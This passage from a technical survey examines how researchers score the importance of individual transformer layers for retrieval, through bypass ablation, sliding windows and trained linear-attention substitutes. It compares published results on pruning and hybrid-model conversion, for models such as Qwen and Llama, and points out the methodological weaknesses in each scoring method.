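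Such a control is not possible for whole layers. Wang could draw other heads from the same layers, but a model has only one layer at each depth, and a random layer from another depth is not a fair match if depth itself affects the score. Researchers can instead compare how removing the same layer affects different tasks.

Mean ablation also has limits, and the choice of reference texts is especially important for retrieval. Suppose every reference prompt ends with a question about a door code, and some layer always adds a vector there that causes a later layer to retrieve a number. The average output contains this vector, so mean ablation preserves it and the layer scores close to zero, even though the model could not retrieve the code without the vector. The same layer would score high if the reference texts were ordinary prose.

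The mean can also be an output the layer never produces. For example, if a layer adds either +5 or −5, its mean is 0. There is little reason to expect mean ablation to remove the dominance of layer 0, because much of what layer 0 adds depends on the individual token, and replacing it with one vector for all tokens deletes that information too.

### Layers that matter and layers that change

Some methods for adapting models look for the layers that change most in training. Abbes and colleagues call this second kind of importance Plasticity. They fine-tune the model on a task and measure the size of the change ΔWₗ in the weights of each layer:

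P(l) = ‖ΔWₗ‖ = √(sum of the squared changes in all entries)

They mostly used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. They then compared the Plasticity ranking with the Necessity ranking on ten tasks. In the eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the average correlation for each model ranged from −0.06 to −0.74, with a mean of −0.39. The two rankings therefore tend to run in opposite directions, but they are far from exact opposites. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the layers that change most are typically among layers 24 to 31, but layer 31 is also among the six with the highest Necessity. In two larger transformers, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation was close to zero.

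Layer 0 does not produce this opposition by itself. When Abbes and colleagues left it out of both rankings, the mean correlation moved only from −0.39 to −0.35. A big shift was unlikely because layer 0 is only one item in each ranking, however large its score. Training all weights instead of a LoRA correction also gave a negative correlation in all eight models.

Another of their checks weakens the result for Qwen3-8B. They limited both measures to the same sublayer, so that differences between attention and feed-forward sublayers could not affect the comparison. The correlation for attention was −0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B but only −0.07 in Qwen3-8B, where the correlation for feed-forward sublayers was +0.15. The opposition between the two kinds of importance is therefore well supported for whole layers of small and medium-sized transformers, but not for attention sublayers in general.

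A plausible reason for the pattern is that fine-tuning changes a model where doing so disrupts the least. A late layer can alter the output directly, while a change in an early layer disturbs everything that later layers compute from it. Removing an early layer is damaging for the same reason.

Quick substitutes for ablation differ in whether they track Necessity or Plasticity. In the transformers, the size of a layer's gradient, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the layer's weights, had an average correlation of +0.47 with Necessity and −0.66 with Plasticity. The size of a layer's activations had an average correlation of −0.35 with Necessity and +0.84 with Plasticity. Someone who ranks layers by activation size to save computing time may therefore keep full attention in layers that adapt easily and remove it from layers the model already depends on.

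### Pruned layers and retrieval

Leave-one-out scores have long been used in pruning, which removes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. In 2024, Men and colleagues (ShortGPT) and Gromov and colleagues (in a study of deeper layers) found that many layers could be removed with little loss on common benchmarks, and that deep layers seemed especially dispensable.

The benchmarks did not capture all of the damage from removing layers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) used ShortGPT to prune Qwen3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell gradually as more layers were removed, but scores on AIME24, a set of competition problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning, collapsed after the removal of a single layer and were close to zero once 10% of the layers were removed. Newer, improved pruning methods replace the removed layers with a linear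 map, and *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) finds that this changes which layers are best to remove together.

Nepal and colleagues found that mathematical reasoning depends on a few middle or late layers of a model. Removing layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 60–80%. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote a fluent solution in the right order but calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drops were only 10–30%, and no layer stood out. Those questions came without accompanying text, so they tested knowledge from training. The result therefore does not show how removing a layer affects retrieval from a prompt.

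In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and measured the model's accuracy at key-value lookup, a direct test of retrieval from a prompt. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but accuracy stayed almost perfect when any later layer was removed. They conclude that retrieval is encoded mainly in early layers and that middle and deep layers contribute less.

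The profile is weak evidence for that conclusion because other tasks give nearly the same profile. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model chooses the best ending for a short description, removing early layers from the same model lowered accuracy by 30 or 50 points, depending on how Song and colleagues computed it. Removing later layers made almost no difference. HellaSwag offers four endings per question, so a model that guesses still scores about 25%, and accuracy can drop less than it can on lookup. The early layers are evidently necessary for both tasks, but this would also be true if the model could not process text at all without them.

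The flat part of the profile is also ambiguous because the middle and deep layers may be able to substitute for one another, as in Qwen3.5-9B.

Likelihood scoring may miss some of the damage from removing a layer. Song and colleagues used it for key-value lookup, checking only whether the model assigned the correct option a higher probability than the others. On MMLU, they compared it with scoring the answers the model generated. Under likelihood scoring, most of the losses in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B came from removing the earliest layers, but when the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial losses.

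One likely reason is that errors accumulate in generated text. If removing a layer lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting twenty steps in a row right falls from 82% to 12%. Errors also accumulate when a model copies a long identifier token by token, so a lookup test with written answers might well reveal important layers in the flat part of the profile.

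A low score on a long written answer can also mean that the model stopped early. *DepthKV* (2026) pruned the key-value cache of one layer at a time while models summarised long documents. The layers where pruning most reduced the quality of the summaries were also those where it made them shorter. A test with a short answer of fixed length, such as a seven-digit number, largely avoids this problem.

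Song and colleagues suspected that LLaMA-3.1-8B was too capable to show any dependence on middle layers, so they repeated the lookup with the older LLaMA-1 7B. Removing either of its first two layers lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. Removing layer 8 or layer 10, at relative depths of 0.26 and 0.32, also lowered it noticeably. They then disabled the attention heads in these two layers one by one. Disabling any of a few heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points, and disabling some heads in layer 10 had a smaller effect.

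Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models may spread retrieval over more layers. The two models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so size is an unlikely cause here, and LLaMA-3.1 was also trained on far more text. The drops at layers 8 and 10 are still better evidence about retrieval than those at the first layers, because removing nearby layers did not cause comparable damage and individual heads accounted for part of the effect. The evidence lacks a second task on the same model. If LLaMA-1 7B also lost commonsense accuracy without layer 8, the drop in lookup performance would again reflect general damage.

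## Scoring a layer by limiting or replacing its attention

Removing a layer's attention tests whether the model needs it at all, so the model may break down even if that attention only covers the last few words. To test whether the model needs exact access to distant tokens, researchers instead keep the layer's attention but shorten its reach or give it a poorer memory. A layer with purely local attention should then score close to zero.

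| Change to one layer's attention | Nearby tokens | Distant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | no access | no access |
| Sliding window | exact access | no direct access |
| Trained linear attention | approximate access | compressed memory |

Limiting a layer's attention to a window removes different information than replacing it with linear attention. Suppose a layer carries forward the fact that a long document began as a rental contract. Linear attention can keep this fact in its state, but a layer limited to a window loses it unless other layers pass it on. A layer that supplies only the gist of distant text can therefore score high with a window and low with linear attention.

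Researchers can limit or replace attention in one layer of the intact model, or do so in every layer and then restore full attention to one. The two methods can rank the same layers differently, because only the first leaves other full-attention layers that can make up for the loss.

### Limiting a layer to a window

Half of the 36 layers in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, already limit attention to a window of 128 tokens, and the other 18 have full attention. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) tested which of the 18 could also use a window. They limited one layer at a time to the most recent 8,192 tokens and compared the modified model with the original. They scored each layer by the mean squared difference between the vectors that the two models compute just before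 predicting the next token, and separately by the drop in accuracy on AA-LCR, a set of questions that require reasoning over long documents.

Bercovich and colleagues expected the general score to have a "locality bias", since most tokens are predictable from nearby text. The two scores agreed about most layers but differed for some in the middle of the model. With windows in six of the 18 layers, the model scored 17% on AA-LCR when the general score was used to choose the six, and 37% when the AA-LCR score was used. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with short prompts, the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other.

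Part of the 20-point gain may come from choosing the layers and testing them on the same benchmark. The gain was smaller in the other configurations, for example nine points with a 4,096-token window. Because AA-LCR tests reasoning as well as retrieval, a high score does not show that a layer copies anything.

A window can also cause damage unrelated to distance. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, known as attention sinks, when no other token is useful. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes a catastrophic loss of performance once the window has moved past these tokens. This is probably because softmax weights always add up to 1. If a head gave 90% of its weight to the first token and the rest to tokens inside the window, losing the first token would make each remaining weight ten times as large. The usual remedy is to let every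 position attend to the first few tokens as well as to its window. Otherwise, a layer can score high just because it has lost its sink.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation*, worked in the other direction. (FARS, an automated research system, designed and ran the experiments, and the human authors confirmed that the results came from code that had actually run.) The model was the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. The procedure first gives every layer a window of 2,048 tokens, plus access to the first ten tokens of the text. It then switches one layer l at a time to full attention and records how much the loss on the answer falls:

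Δ(l) = Loss(window in every layer) − Loss(full attention in layer l only)

The answers come with the prompts, so the model only has to assign probabilities to them. Scoring takes 37 runs per prompt and no training. With 64 prompts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, it took about 15 minutes on four GPUs.

Tang and colleagues then used full attention in the nine highest-scoring layers and tested the model on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. The prompts averaged about 24,000 tokens.

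| Layers with full attention | Accuracy on LongMemEval |
|---|---|
| all 36 | 73.0% |
| 18, evenly spaced | 65.0% |
| 9 with the highest scores | 64.6% |
| 9, evenly spaced | 54.2% |
| 9 chosen from attention patterns | 38.2% |

The nine layers chosen by score did as well as 18 evenly spaced ones. Their lead over nine evenly spaced layers is unlikely to be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. However, the figures for even spacing come from an earlier study with the same settings. The choice of layers was fairly stable: scoring with 16 prompts instead of 64 selected seven of the same nine layers, and accuracy was 62.2%.

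However, the score measures only how much a layer needs to look far back while the model processes the prompt, because the windows apply only then. Once the model starts writing, every layer has full attention in both conditions. A layer that fetches the digits of a door code one by one during the answer can do so in both, and may score close to zero. This may be why the scores are so small. The highest, for layer 15, is 0.011, which means that full attention there raises the probability of a typical answer token by about 1%.

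Tang and colleagues repeated the scoring with 1,500-token prompts to check that the score reflects distance and not a general sensitivity to change. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31 and shared just three of their top nine layers. But a 1,500-token prompt fits inside the window, so window and full attention do the same computation, and the short-prompt scores may be little more than rounding error. If so, the weak correlation is no evidence against general sensitivity. A better control would use the same long prompts and measure the loss on tokens that the model can predict from nearby text.

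### Swapping in a linear substitute

Replacing a layer's attention takes more preparation than limiting it, because the substitute has to be trained. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, start by copying the query, key, value and output matrices of every attention sublayer into a new linear layer. They then train each linear layer separately. It receives the same input x as the original sublayer and learns to reproduce its output, by minimising

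‖Linear(x) − Attention(x)‖²

while all the other weights stay fixed. Finally, they put one trained substitute into the original model, measure retrieval and commonsense accuracy, put the original attention back and go on to the next layer. The drop in retrieval accuracy is the basis of the layer's score, which Chen and colleagues set against the drop in commonsense accuracy.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distill-then-Replace*, train their substitutes in the same way but make the replacements cumulative. In each round they try a substitute in every layer that still has full attention, and keep the one that leaves the highest accuracy on a chosen task. They stop when accuracy falls too far.

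Replacing full attention with linear attention sometimes improved accuracy. On SWDE, the test of extracting facts from web pages, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 86.4% with full attention in every layer and 89.3% with linear attention in five of its 28 layers. A replacement score can therefore be negative, meaning the model does better on that task without the layer's full attention. Replacing more layers did reduce accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dropped from 85.8% to 81.8% on SWDE with linear attention in 11 of its 28 layers, close to the limit that Xia and colleagues had set.

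Neither group retrains the rest of the model before scoring a replacement. This saves compute, but a layer can then score high because of damage that a little training would repair. Li and colleagues replaced 21 of the 28 layers in the same Llama model, retrained it and still measured 85.1% on SWDE. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different linear layers and test settings, but it suggests that much of the damage measured without retraining comes from poor fit between the substitute and its neighbouring layers.

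### Restoring one layer and retraining

The restoration method of Li and colleagues makes retraining part of the score:

1. They give every layer linear attention. The new attention sublayers learn to match the original's internal vectors on 100 million tokens of text, and then the whole model learns to match the original's predictions on 600 million tokens.
2. They put one original layer, with its full attention, back into this all-linear model.
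3. They repeat both rounds of training.
4. They measure how far the predictions still are from those of the original model on text held out from training.

The distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If the original model gives a possible next token y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), then

KL = Σ_y p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The KL divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities, and large if the new model assigns a low probability to a token that is likely under the original. Suppose the original gives "4917" a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1, while the new model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × ln 3 + 0.1 × ln(1/7), or about 0.79. The importance score is the average KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the layer that brings the model closest to the original ranks first.

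This takes a lot of compute, because each layer needs its own 700 million tokens of training, or about 25 billion for a 36-layer model. Lan and colleagues put the total for the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B at 1,072 GPU hours, compared with 15 for the one-layer swaps of Chen and colleagues. Much of the training may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues found that all but one of the selected layers were settled after 25–40% of the second round, and that the last choice changed the RULER score by less than one percentage point. Stopping early would have saved 58–74% of the tokens.

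The last step uses ordinary web text, not a retrieval test, but it starts from an all-linear model rather than an intact one. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with the locality bias that Bercovich and colleagues describe. In an intact model, other layers can make up for a missing long-range lookup, so a general measure mostly detects small disturbances in local prediction. In an all-linear model, the linear layers already do most of the local processing, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from tokens that require exact recall, which would match the *Zoology* result for models without attention.

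How the gap is measured still matters. In a variant of restoration, Li and colleagues used only the first round of training and scored each layer by how closely the internal vectors matched. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the five highest-ranked layers were 33, 32, 34, 31 and 35, all at the end of the model. A hybrid with full attention in the nine highest-ranked layers scored 54.1% on RULER, compared with 86.3% for the nine layers chosen by KL score. One likely reason is that values in the residual stream tend to grow with depth, so errors in the last layers dominate a sum of squared differences.

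### Why one layer can rank both first and last

Bypass and restoration can rank the same layer very differently, as they do with layer 1 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Bypassing its attention harms plain key-value lookup more than bypassing any other layer's. In the task that requires adding up several values, only bypassing layer 0 does more harm, but restoration ranks layer 1 last of the 36 layers.

Both rankings can be right because they use different comparisons. Let M(full), M(linear) and M(none) be a model's retrieval accuracy with full attention, trained linear attention or no attention in one particular layer. Then

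M(full) − M(none) = [M(full) − M(linear)] + [M(linear) − M(none)]

The left side is the bypass score. The first bracket is the replacement score, which measures what only full attention can contribute, and the second measures what linear attention could contribute equally well. If accuracy is 96% with full attention, 95% with linear attention and 3% with no attention, the bypass score is 93 points and the replacement score is 1 point. This sum does not apply exactly to restoration, which uses a different starting model and measure, but restoration also compares full attention with linear attention rather than with no attention.

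Layer 1 may well be such a case. A layer near the input could add information about preceding tokens that later layers need to find "4917". Bypassing the layer would delete that information, so retrieval would fail. But a linear layer can also learn to look back one or two tokens, so full attention would add almost nothing.

Two other results fit this explanation. In Li and colleagues' tests, layer 1 also ranks second when the measure is perplexity on ordinary text, so bypassing it harms much besides retrieval. The other result comes from greedy removal, which begins with full attention in every layer, converts the layer whose conversion does the least harm, retrains briefly and repeats. The layers converted last count as the most important. Layer 1 ranks as the least important in greedy removal, as it does in restoration. The two methods start from opposite ends, but both use a trained linear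 substitute.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the ranking depends on the starting model. Greedy removal, which starts from the intact model, ranks layers 0 and 1 first and second, while restoration, which starts from the all-linear model, ranks them 26th and 25th of 28. An imperfect substitute in an early layer changes the input of every later layer, and brief retraining may not be enough for an otherwise intact model to adjust. In the all-linear model, the later layers have already adapted to linear attention below them.

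*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Wang et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence that adaptation changes the apparent importance of the first layers. Its method jointly chooses which seven layers of a 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B hybrid use full attention. The seven included layers 0, 1, 2 and 26 when the model's weights stayed fixed during the choice, but layers 6, 17, 19 and 20 replaced those four when the weights could adapt. After the same final training, the hybrid chosen with adapting weights scored 74.5% on RULER, compared with 69.6% for the one chosen with fixed weights.

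Because of the retraining, a low restoration score does not prove that a layer never retrieves in the original transformer. The score shows which layers a converted model should keep, which is only indirect evidence about how the original model works.

### How well the selected layers retrieve

Li and colleagues compared the methods by building a hybrid from each ranking. All the hybrids used the same training data and the same linear attention, Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with a gate that lets old content fade. The table gives RULER scores for hybrids with full attention in a quarter of the layers (nine in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and seven in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct).

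| How the full-attention layers were chosen | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | 86.3% | 75.4% |
| Greedy removal | 82.6% | 49.5% |
| Bypass, key-value lookup | 75.4% | 60.5% |
| Bypass, summing task | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| Bypass, perplexity | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| Even spacing | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| *Original model, full attention everywhere* | 91.7% | 89.3% |
| *No full attention* | 12.4% | 4.3% |

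Restoration scores highest for both models, beating the best bypass ranking by 11 points in Qwen and 15 in Llama. The bypass ranking for key-value lookup does contain useful information, since four of its top nine layers in Qwen are also among restoration's nine. But it also includes layers 0 and 1, which restoration leaves out. The perplexity ranking does worse still. In Qwen it selects layers 0 and 1, layer 27 and the last six layers, and the resulting hybrid retrieves less well than one with even spacing.

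In Qwen, greedy removal scores only four points below restoration, and the two methods agree on seven of nine layers. In Llama, they agree on four of seven. For the other three, greedy removal keeps layers 0, 1 and 10 while restoration keeps 8, 14 and 15, and this difference lowers greedy removal's score by 26 points. Li and colleagues conclude that finding the most useful layer to add gives a more robust signal than finding the least harmful one to remove. The Llama result supports this conclusion, but it comes from one model, and the gap in Qwen is much smaller.

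Restoration is not the best ranking for every number of full-attention layers. With full attention in only one eighth of Qwen's layers, it scores almost five points less than the average of the restoration and greedy-removal rankings. With full attention in half of the layers, the choice of ranking matters less, and even the summing-task bypass scores only about three points below restoration.

The advantage also varies with model size. At a quarter of the layers, restoration beats even spacing by 12 points in Qwen2.5-7B (85.8% against 73.6%) and by six in Qwen2.5-1.5B (54.1% against 47.8%). The next best method at both sizes is SMART, an earlier method that combines similar KL scores with rules about spacing. It scores four points below restoration in the larger model and three below in the smaller one. In the smaller model, no method of choosing seven layers comes close to the original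 model's 87.4%.

### Dependence on the substitute

A replacement score measures the difference between full attention and one substitute. If the substitute is weak, a layer may score high even though a better linear layer could replace it. Li and colleagues tested for this by repeating the restoration procedure with gated linear attention (GLA), which lets stored content fade at a rate that depends on the text but has no delta rule.

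They compared the sets of layers selected with the two substitutes using the Jaccard index, the number of layers in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With a quarter of the layers selected, the index averaged 0.65 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen over the selection training. That corresponds to five or six shared layers out of seven in Llama and about six out of nine in Qwen. Two random sets of these sizes would share about two layers, for an index of roughly 0.14.

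The few layers in dispute have a large effect. Li and colleagues took the layers they had selected with Gated DeltaNet and used them in a hybrid with GLA:

| Layers selected with | Linear attention in the hybrid | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet | 86.3% | 75.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | GLA | 84.1% | 69.3% |
| GLA | GLA | 69.2% | 65.0% |

The GLA hybrid does better with the layers chosen for Gated DeltaNet than with those chosen for GLA, by 15 points in Qwen. This suggests that the choice of substitute matters mostly because some substitutes measure the layers better, not because each needs its own set. Gated DeltaNet has the better memory, so what it still cannot do is more likely to be exact long-range retrieval. The gap that GLA leaves probably includes other things that full attention does better, and these can push less useful layers up the ranking. The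 difference appears only when few layers are selected. With a third or half of the layers selected, the hybrids built entirely with GLA score within two points of those built entirely with Gated DeltaNet.

Xia and colleagues found less dependence on the substitute mechanism. Their procedure replaced layers in much the same order with GLA as with JetBlock, another linear mechanism. The order varied more between models and tasks, so they conclude that the best order depends more on these than on the linear mechanism. But they show this for CommonsenseQA and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts. Neither requires much exact recall from far back, so differences between the substitutes' memories have little chance to affect the order.

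The comparisons by Lan and colleagues are a harder test for restoration. The researchers built hybrids from two smaller Qwen3 models with three kinds of linear attention, including Lightning Attention, in which stored content fades at a fixed rate regardless of the text. They kept full attention in a quarter of the layers. The table again gives RULER scores, and "One-layer swap" is the method of Chen and colleagues.

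| Linear attention | Model | Even spacing | Restoration | One-layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning | Qwen3-0.6B | 50.3% | 43.9% | 49.5% |
| Lightning | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.4% | 47.6% | 63.7% |
| GLA | Qwen3-0.6B | 50.3% | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| GLA | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3% | 50.9% | 57.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Qwen3-0.6B | 52.6% | 56.9% | 50.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5% | 71.7% | 68.7% |

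Restoration beats even spacing at both sizes only with Gated DeltaNet, the substitute with the best memory. Its lead is about four points, close to the six that Li and colleagues measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B. With Lightning Attention, restoration is worse than even spacing at both sizes, by 13 points in the larger model. The one-layer swap shows no clear pattern, beating even spacing in three of the six cases.

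The difference is larger on a pure retrieval test. In their earlier experiments with Lightning Attention, Lan and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B hybrids search for a needle in 128,000 tokens. Evenly spaced layers scored 16.4%, layers chosen by restoration 9.4%, and layers chosen by one-layer swaps 67.4%. If restoration failed because the substitute was weak, the layers it selects with Gated DeltaNet should also work well in a Lightning hybrid, as they did in the GLA hybrids of Li and colleagues. Testing this would take only one more round of conversion, since the layers can be chosen with one kind of linear attention and the final model built with another.

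## Telling retrieval layers from layers that handle local syntax

A layer can score high on a retrieval test either because it retrieves or because the whole model fails without it. Li and colleagues bypassed the attention of each of the 36 layers in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ranked the layers by seven measures. Five depend on the content of the prompt: key-value lookup, summing several looked-up values, the same sums with chains of aliases, variable tracking and word counting. The other two measure how much perplexity rises and how much the model's final internal vectors change on ordinary text. Layers 0 and 1 rank first and second on all seven measures, so their high retrieval scores don't show that they specialise in retrieval.

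### What makes a layer selective

A layer is selective for retrieval if removing it harms retrieval much more than other abilities. Comparing the drops in accuracy isn't enough to establish this, because tests have different floors. A model that guesses scores almost 0% when it has to copy a random number, 25% on questions with four options and 50% on grammatical minimal pairs. It is fairer to compare how much of its above-chance accuracy the model loses on each test:

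loss = (A_intact − A_ablated) / (A_intact − A_chance)

Suppose an intact model scores 96% on lookup and 86% on minimal pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Removing one layer lowers the scores to 10% and 82%, so the model loses 90% of its lookup ability and 11% of its grammatical ability. Removing another layer lowers them to 0% and 50%, so the model loses both abilities entirely, although the unequal drops of 96 and 36 points make this layer look specialised too.

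Lookup may also be more fragile than grammar, because one wrong token makes a copied identifier wrong. Mild damage anywhere in the model could therefore lower lookup accuracy while leaving grammar almost intact.

A double dissociation answers the objection that one task may simply be more fragile than the other. The term comes from neuropsychology, where researchers compare patients with different brain injuries. Here it means that removing one layer harms lookup more than grammar, while removing another harms grammar more than lookup. A difference in fragility could explain one of these results but not both.

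The ablation must also be able to lower scores on the control test. An attention window changes nothing in isolated sentences that fit inside it, as with the short prompts that Tang and colleagues used, so the minimal pairs should come at the end of the same long prompts as the lookup questions.

### The HALO score

Chen and colleagues combine the two kinds of damage in a single number. They use it in HALO, their procedure for converting Qwen3 transformers into hybrids called HypeNet, to decide which quarter of the layers keep full attention. Let R(i) and C(i) be the recall and commonsense accuracy, from 0 to 1, of a model in which only layer i has linear attention. The score is

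s(i) = [maxⱼ R(j) − R(i)] / [maxⱼ C(j) − C(i) + ε]

where ε = 0.000001 prevents division by zero. R is the average on three extraction tests, SQuAD, FDA and SWDE. C is the average on HellaSwag and on two sets of multiple-choice science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The maxima run over all the one-layer replacements. The score therefore compares each replacement with the best one rather than with the intact model, and neither drop can be negative.

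For example, suppose that the best recall after any one-layer replacement in an invented model is 80%, and the best commonsense accuracy is 60%. Three of the model's layers give these results:

| Layer replaced | Recall | Commonsense | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 58% | 0.30 / 0.02 | 15 |
| B | 0% | 25% | 0.80 / 0.35 | 2.3 |
| C | 79% | 59.5% | 0.01 / 0.005 | 2 |

Layer A is the kind of layer the score is meant to identify, since replacing its attention greatly lowers recall and affects little else. Replacing layer B's attention ruins the model, but its score is still above 1 because commonsense accuracy can't fall much below the 25% expected from guessing. A score of 1 therefore does not separate selective damage from general damage. Replacing layer C's attention hardly affects either ability.

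Now suppose that the commonsense accuracy for layer C is 59.9% instead of 59.5%. Its score rises from 2 to 10. If the accuracy is 60%, layer C ties for the best commonsense result, and only ε remains in the denominator:

0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000

Layer C now ranks far above layer A, although replacing layer C's attention lowers recall by only one percentage point. A half-point difference in commonsense accuracy can easily be due to the choice of questions. With 5,000 questions, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, although the error is smaller for differences between models that answer the same questions.

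This problem affects every model, because one layer always has the best commonsense accuracy, which makes its denominator ε. Unless that layer also has the best recall, a recall drop of just 0.1 percentage points gives it a score of 1,000, so the layer whose replacement harms commonsense accuracy least will almost always rank at or near the top. A larger ε, such as 0.01, would prevent this. Layers A and B would then score 10 and 2.2, and layer C would score only 1 even when it ties for the best commonsense result.

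Such instability could explain some of the large differences between models in the published rankings. Layer 0 ranks 27th of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B, first of 36 in Qwen3-4B and 33rd of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The rankings alone are not enough to tell whether the score is unreliable or the models differ.

### How well the HALO score chooses layers

To test the score, Chen and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B into several hybrids, using the same training each time. Most had seven full-attention layers, chosen in different ways. The table gives each hybrid's commonsense accuracy and the share of single needles it found in texts of three lengths.

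| Choice of full-attention layers | Commonsense | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALO score | 55.9% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 79.9% |
| Jet-Nemotron's method | 55.0% | 88.7% | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| Restoration | 55.3% | 85.7% | 72.8% | 58.3% |
| Even spacing | 54.0% | 78.1% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Even spacing in the second half | 55.8% | 42.5% | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| No full attention | 56.0% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
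| *Original model* | 58.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 38.6% |

The layers with the highest HALO scores beat evenly spaced ones by 17 to 26 points at these lengths. (The original model does badly at 128,000 tokens because its default limit is 40,960. The hybrids encode positions differently in their full-attention layers. With the original encoding, the HALO hybrid found only 19.7% of the needles at that length.)

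Commonsense accuracy hardly depends on which layers keep full attention. It is 56.0% even when none do, so retraining repairs most of the commonsense damage that individual replacements cause. The denominator is therefore not needed to protect commonsense ability in the finished hybrid, but it may still help filter out layers whose replacement harms both recall and commonsense accuracy. Much of the recall lost in those layers may come from a poor substitute, which retraining may also repair. The filter will wrongly exclude a layer that needs full attention for both abilities.

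The experiment does not test the filter separately, since it includes no hybrid with layers chosen by the drop in recall alone. The closest comparison is with Jet-Nemotron, an earlier hybrid whose developers chose layers by their effect on particular tasks. Both methods select layers 6, 9, 21 and 25. For the other three, the HALO score selects layers 2, 3 and 8, and Jet-Nemotron's method selects layers 0, 11 and 19. HALO's selection scores 24 points higher at 32,000 tokens. Leaving out layer 0 may have helped, but the two methods differ in more than the HALO score's denominator.

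The results also cover only single needles and hybrid models with Lightning Attention. In comparisons by Lan and colleagues, the same selection method had no consistent advantage across the full RULER benchmark. The evidence for the HALO score is therefore good for single-needle retrieval with Lightning Attention but weak for retrieval in general.

### Lookup and perplexity favour different layers

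Comparing rankings avoids the division. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a quarter of the layers is nine, and the rankings by Li and colleagues have these layers in their top nine:

| Ability measured when a layer is bypassed | Nine highest-ranked layers |
|---|---|
| Key-value lookup | 0, 1, 5, 17, 18, 19, 20, 26, 27 |
| Associative recall (summing) | 0, 1, 18, 20, 21, 24, 25, 26, 27 |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 0, 1, 27, 30, 31, 32, 33, 34, 35 |

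The two recall tasks share six of their nine layers. Each shares only three with perplexity, layers 0, 1 and 27 in both cases. Two random sets of nine layers out of 36 would share 9 × 9 / 36 = 2.25 on average. They would share six or more only about 0.3% of the time, but three or more about 40% of the time. The agreement between the recall tasks is therefore very unlikely to be chance, while the overlap with perplexity is about what chance would give.

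Apart from the first two layers, which everything depends on, retrieval depends most on layers 17 to 27 and perplexity on the last six. Across the full rankings, lookup has a rank correlation of 0.41 with the summing task and −0.38 with perplexity, so the layers that matter most for lookup tend to matter less for ordinary prediction. The split is similar in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where only layer 0 is in the top seven for both lookup and perplexity.

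The ranks of individual layers in Qwen help to separate retrieval from other uses of the prompt:

| Layer | Lookup | Summing | Word counting | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5th | 4th | 32nd | 33rd |
| 20 | 6th | 5th | 11th | 28th |
| 26 | 3rd | 8th | 7th | 26th |
| 34 | 32nd | 23rd | 21st | 4th |
| 35 | 33rd | 15th | 33rd | 3rd |

Layer 18 is the clearest candidate for a retrieval layer. Layer 26 also ranks high for word counting, so it probably does something that many long-prompt tasks require. Layers 34 and 35 show the opposite pattern to layer 18. These results resemble a double dissociation, which makes it unlikely that lookup is simply the more fragile ability. Because the results are ranks, they don't show how much accuracy the model loses without layer 18, or whether the gap between 5th and 15th place is large.

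The difference matters for hybrid models. The converted Qwen model scored 67.9% on FDA with full attention in the nine layers that rank highest for lookup, but 25.4% with full attention in the nine that rank highest for perplexity. However, a high bypass score does not mean that a layer needs full attention. Layer 20 ranks first by restoration, while layer 18 ranks only 27th.

These rankings do not identify the layers that handle syntax, because perplexity is not a test of grammar. The last layers may rank high on perplexity simply because they prepare the final vector from which the model predicts every token.

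### The older picture: syntax early, long-range meaning late

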